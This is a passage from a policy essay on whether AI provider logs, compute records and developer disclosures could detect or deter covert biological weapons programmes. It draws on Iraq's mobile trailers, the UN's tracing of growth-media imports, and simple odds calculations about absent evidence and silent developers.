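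After the invasion of Iraq, American forces found two trailers with tanks and pipes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence so far of a hidden biological programme. The American team that later searched the country for weapons concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen to fill weather balloons.

Would AI signals have prevented the mistake? They would have found no programme, because there was none to find, so their value depends on how much an absence of evidence should have changed people's minds. If innocent countries never leave a suspicious trace, then:

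new odds of a programme = old odds × (1 − d)

Here d is the chance that a real programme would have left a trace that somebody noticed. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a covert programme exists, which means odds of 9 to 1. If compute records and provider logs would catch only a fifth of such programmes, finding nothing in them lowers the odds to 7.2 to 1, so the analysts should still be 88% sure. If on-site inspections would catch nine in ten, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding nothing with a weak detection method can't clear a suspect. Before the war, UN inspectors visited sites connected with Curveball's story and found nothing to support it.

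Detailed access records could have been more useful evidence than an absence of traces. If the trailers' designers had asked a chatbot about hydrogen and weather balloons, the logs would have supported an innocent explanation months before the invasion. But an analyst who could explain away a wall could also have dismissed the logs as a cover story. Chip counts and benchmark scores would not have helped, because neither shows what is inside a trailer.

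Iraq also shows that an indirect indicator can work. It did have a biological weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In the mid-1990s UN inspectors traced imports of nutrients for growing bacteria and found far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. They confronted the government, which admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It revealed much more after a senior official defected the following month.

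That indicator had two advantages over a chip count. Inspectors could estimate how much of the material a country of Iraq's size needed for medicine, and they had the authority to demand an explanation for any excess. No comparable estimate exists for how much computing a peaceful biology institute needs, and the Convention gives nobody the right to ask for an explanation.

### Do the signals deter, or find only people who are not hiding?

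Supporters of monitoring don't expect it to catch every programme. RAND's strategy relies on early warning and tracing to discourage attacks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, takes a similar approach in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). It wants the United States to invest in model evaluation, DNA screening and microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's characteristics to help trace its origin.

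Provider logs could strengthen this kind of tracing. A conversation about an unusual design is ambiguous at the time, but it would become important evidence if a pathogen with the same features later caused an outbreak. Someone who expects investigators to find the conversation may decide not to start, or may do without the best models and work more slowly. This benefit depends on whether the provider kept the logs and whether the attacker cares about being identified. A government that fears retaliation probably cares a great deal, while a group that plans to claim responsibility doesn't.

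Deterrence is also very hard to measure. If a company gets fewer alarms after announcing stricter monitoring, hazardous work may have declined or moved to where the company can't detect it. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

Sceptics can point out that nearly every disclosure described here comes from someone willing to disclose. In theory, voluntary openness could still expose the secretive. If safe developers publish their risk assessments, people will start to suspect those who don't, and eventually only developers with something to hide will stay silent. This works only if innocent developers rarely stay silent. In Epoch AI's survey, about 97.5% of biology-related models had no reported risk assessment. Even if every hazardous developer says nothing, its silence multiplies the odds that it is hazardous by only:

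1 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 1.03

Mandatory reporting makes a developer's silence more informative, because failing to report then breaks the law. Reporting requirements now apply mainly to a few large companies that outsiders already watch closely. Extending them to smaller biological developers would help more than requiring further detail from the largest companies, though most of the new reports would concern harmless work.

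The claim that these signals narrow the search is more convincing than the claim that they deter. An intelligence agency can't investigate every microbiology institute in a country. If a provider's records show that one of them is working under a false name with a military partner, the agency has a good reason to investigate it, even though the records don't prove there is a weapon. But the agency might then look only where companies have records, and a programme that uses its own machines, or no AI at all, would get less attention than before.

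The unwitting staff of a secret programme can also lead investigators to the people hiding it, because they have no reason to be careful about what they type. An investigator could learn from them that an institute deserves a visit. A court or regulator may be able to order a visit to a company, but a visit to a state's institute still depends on an invitation.
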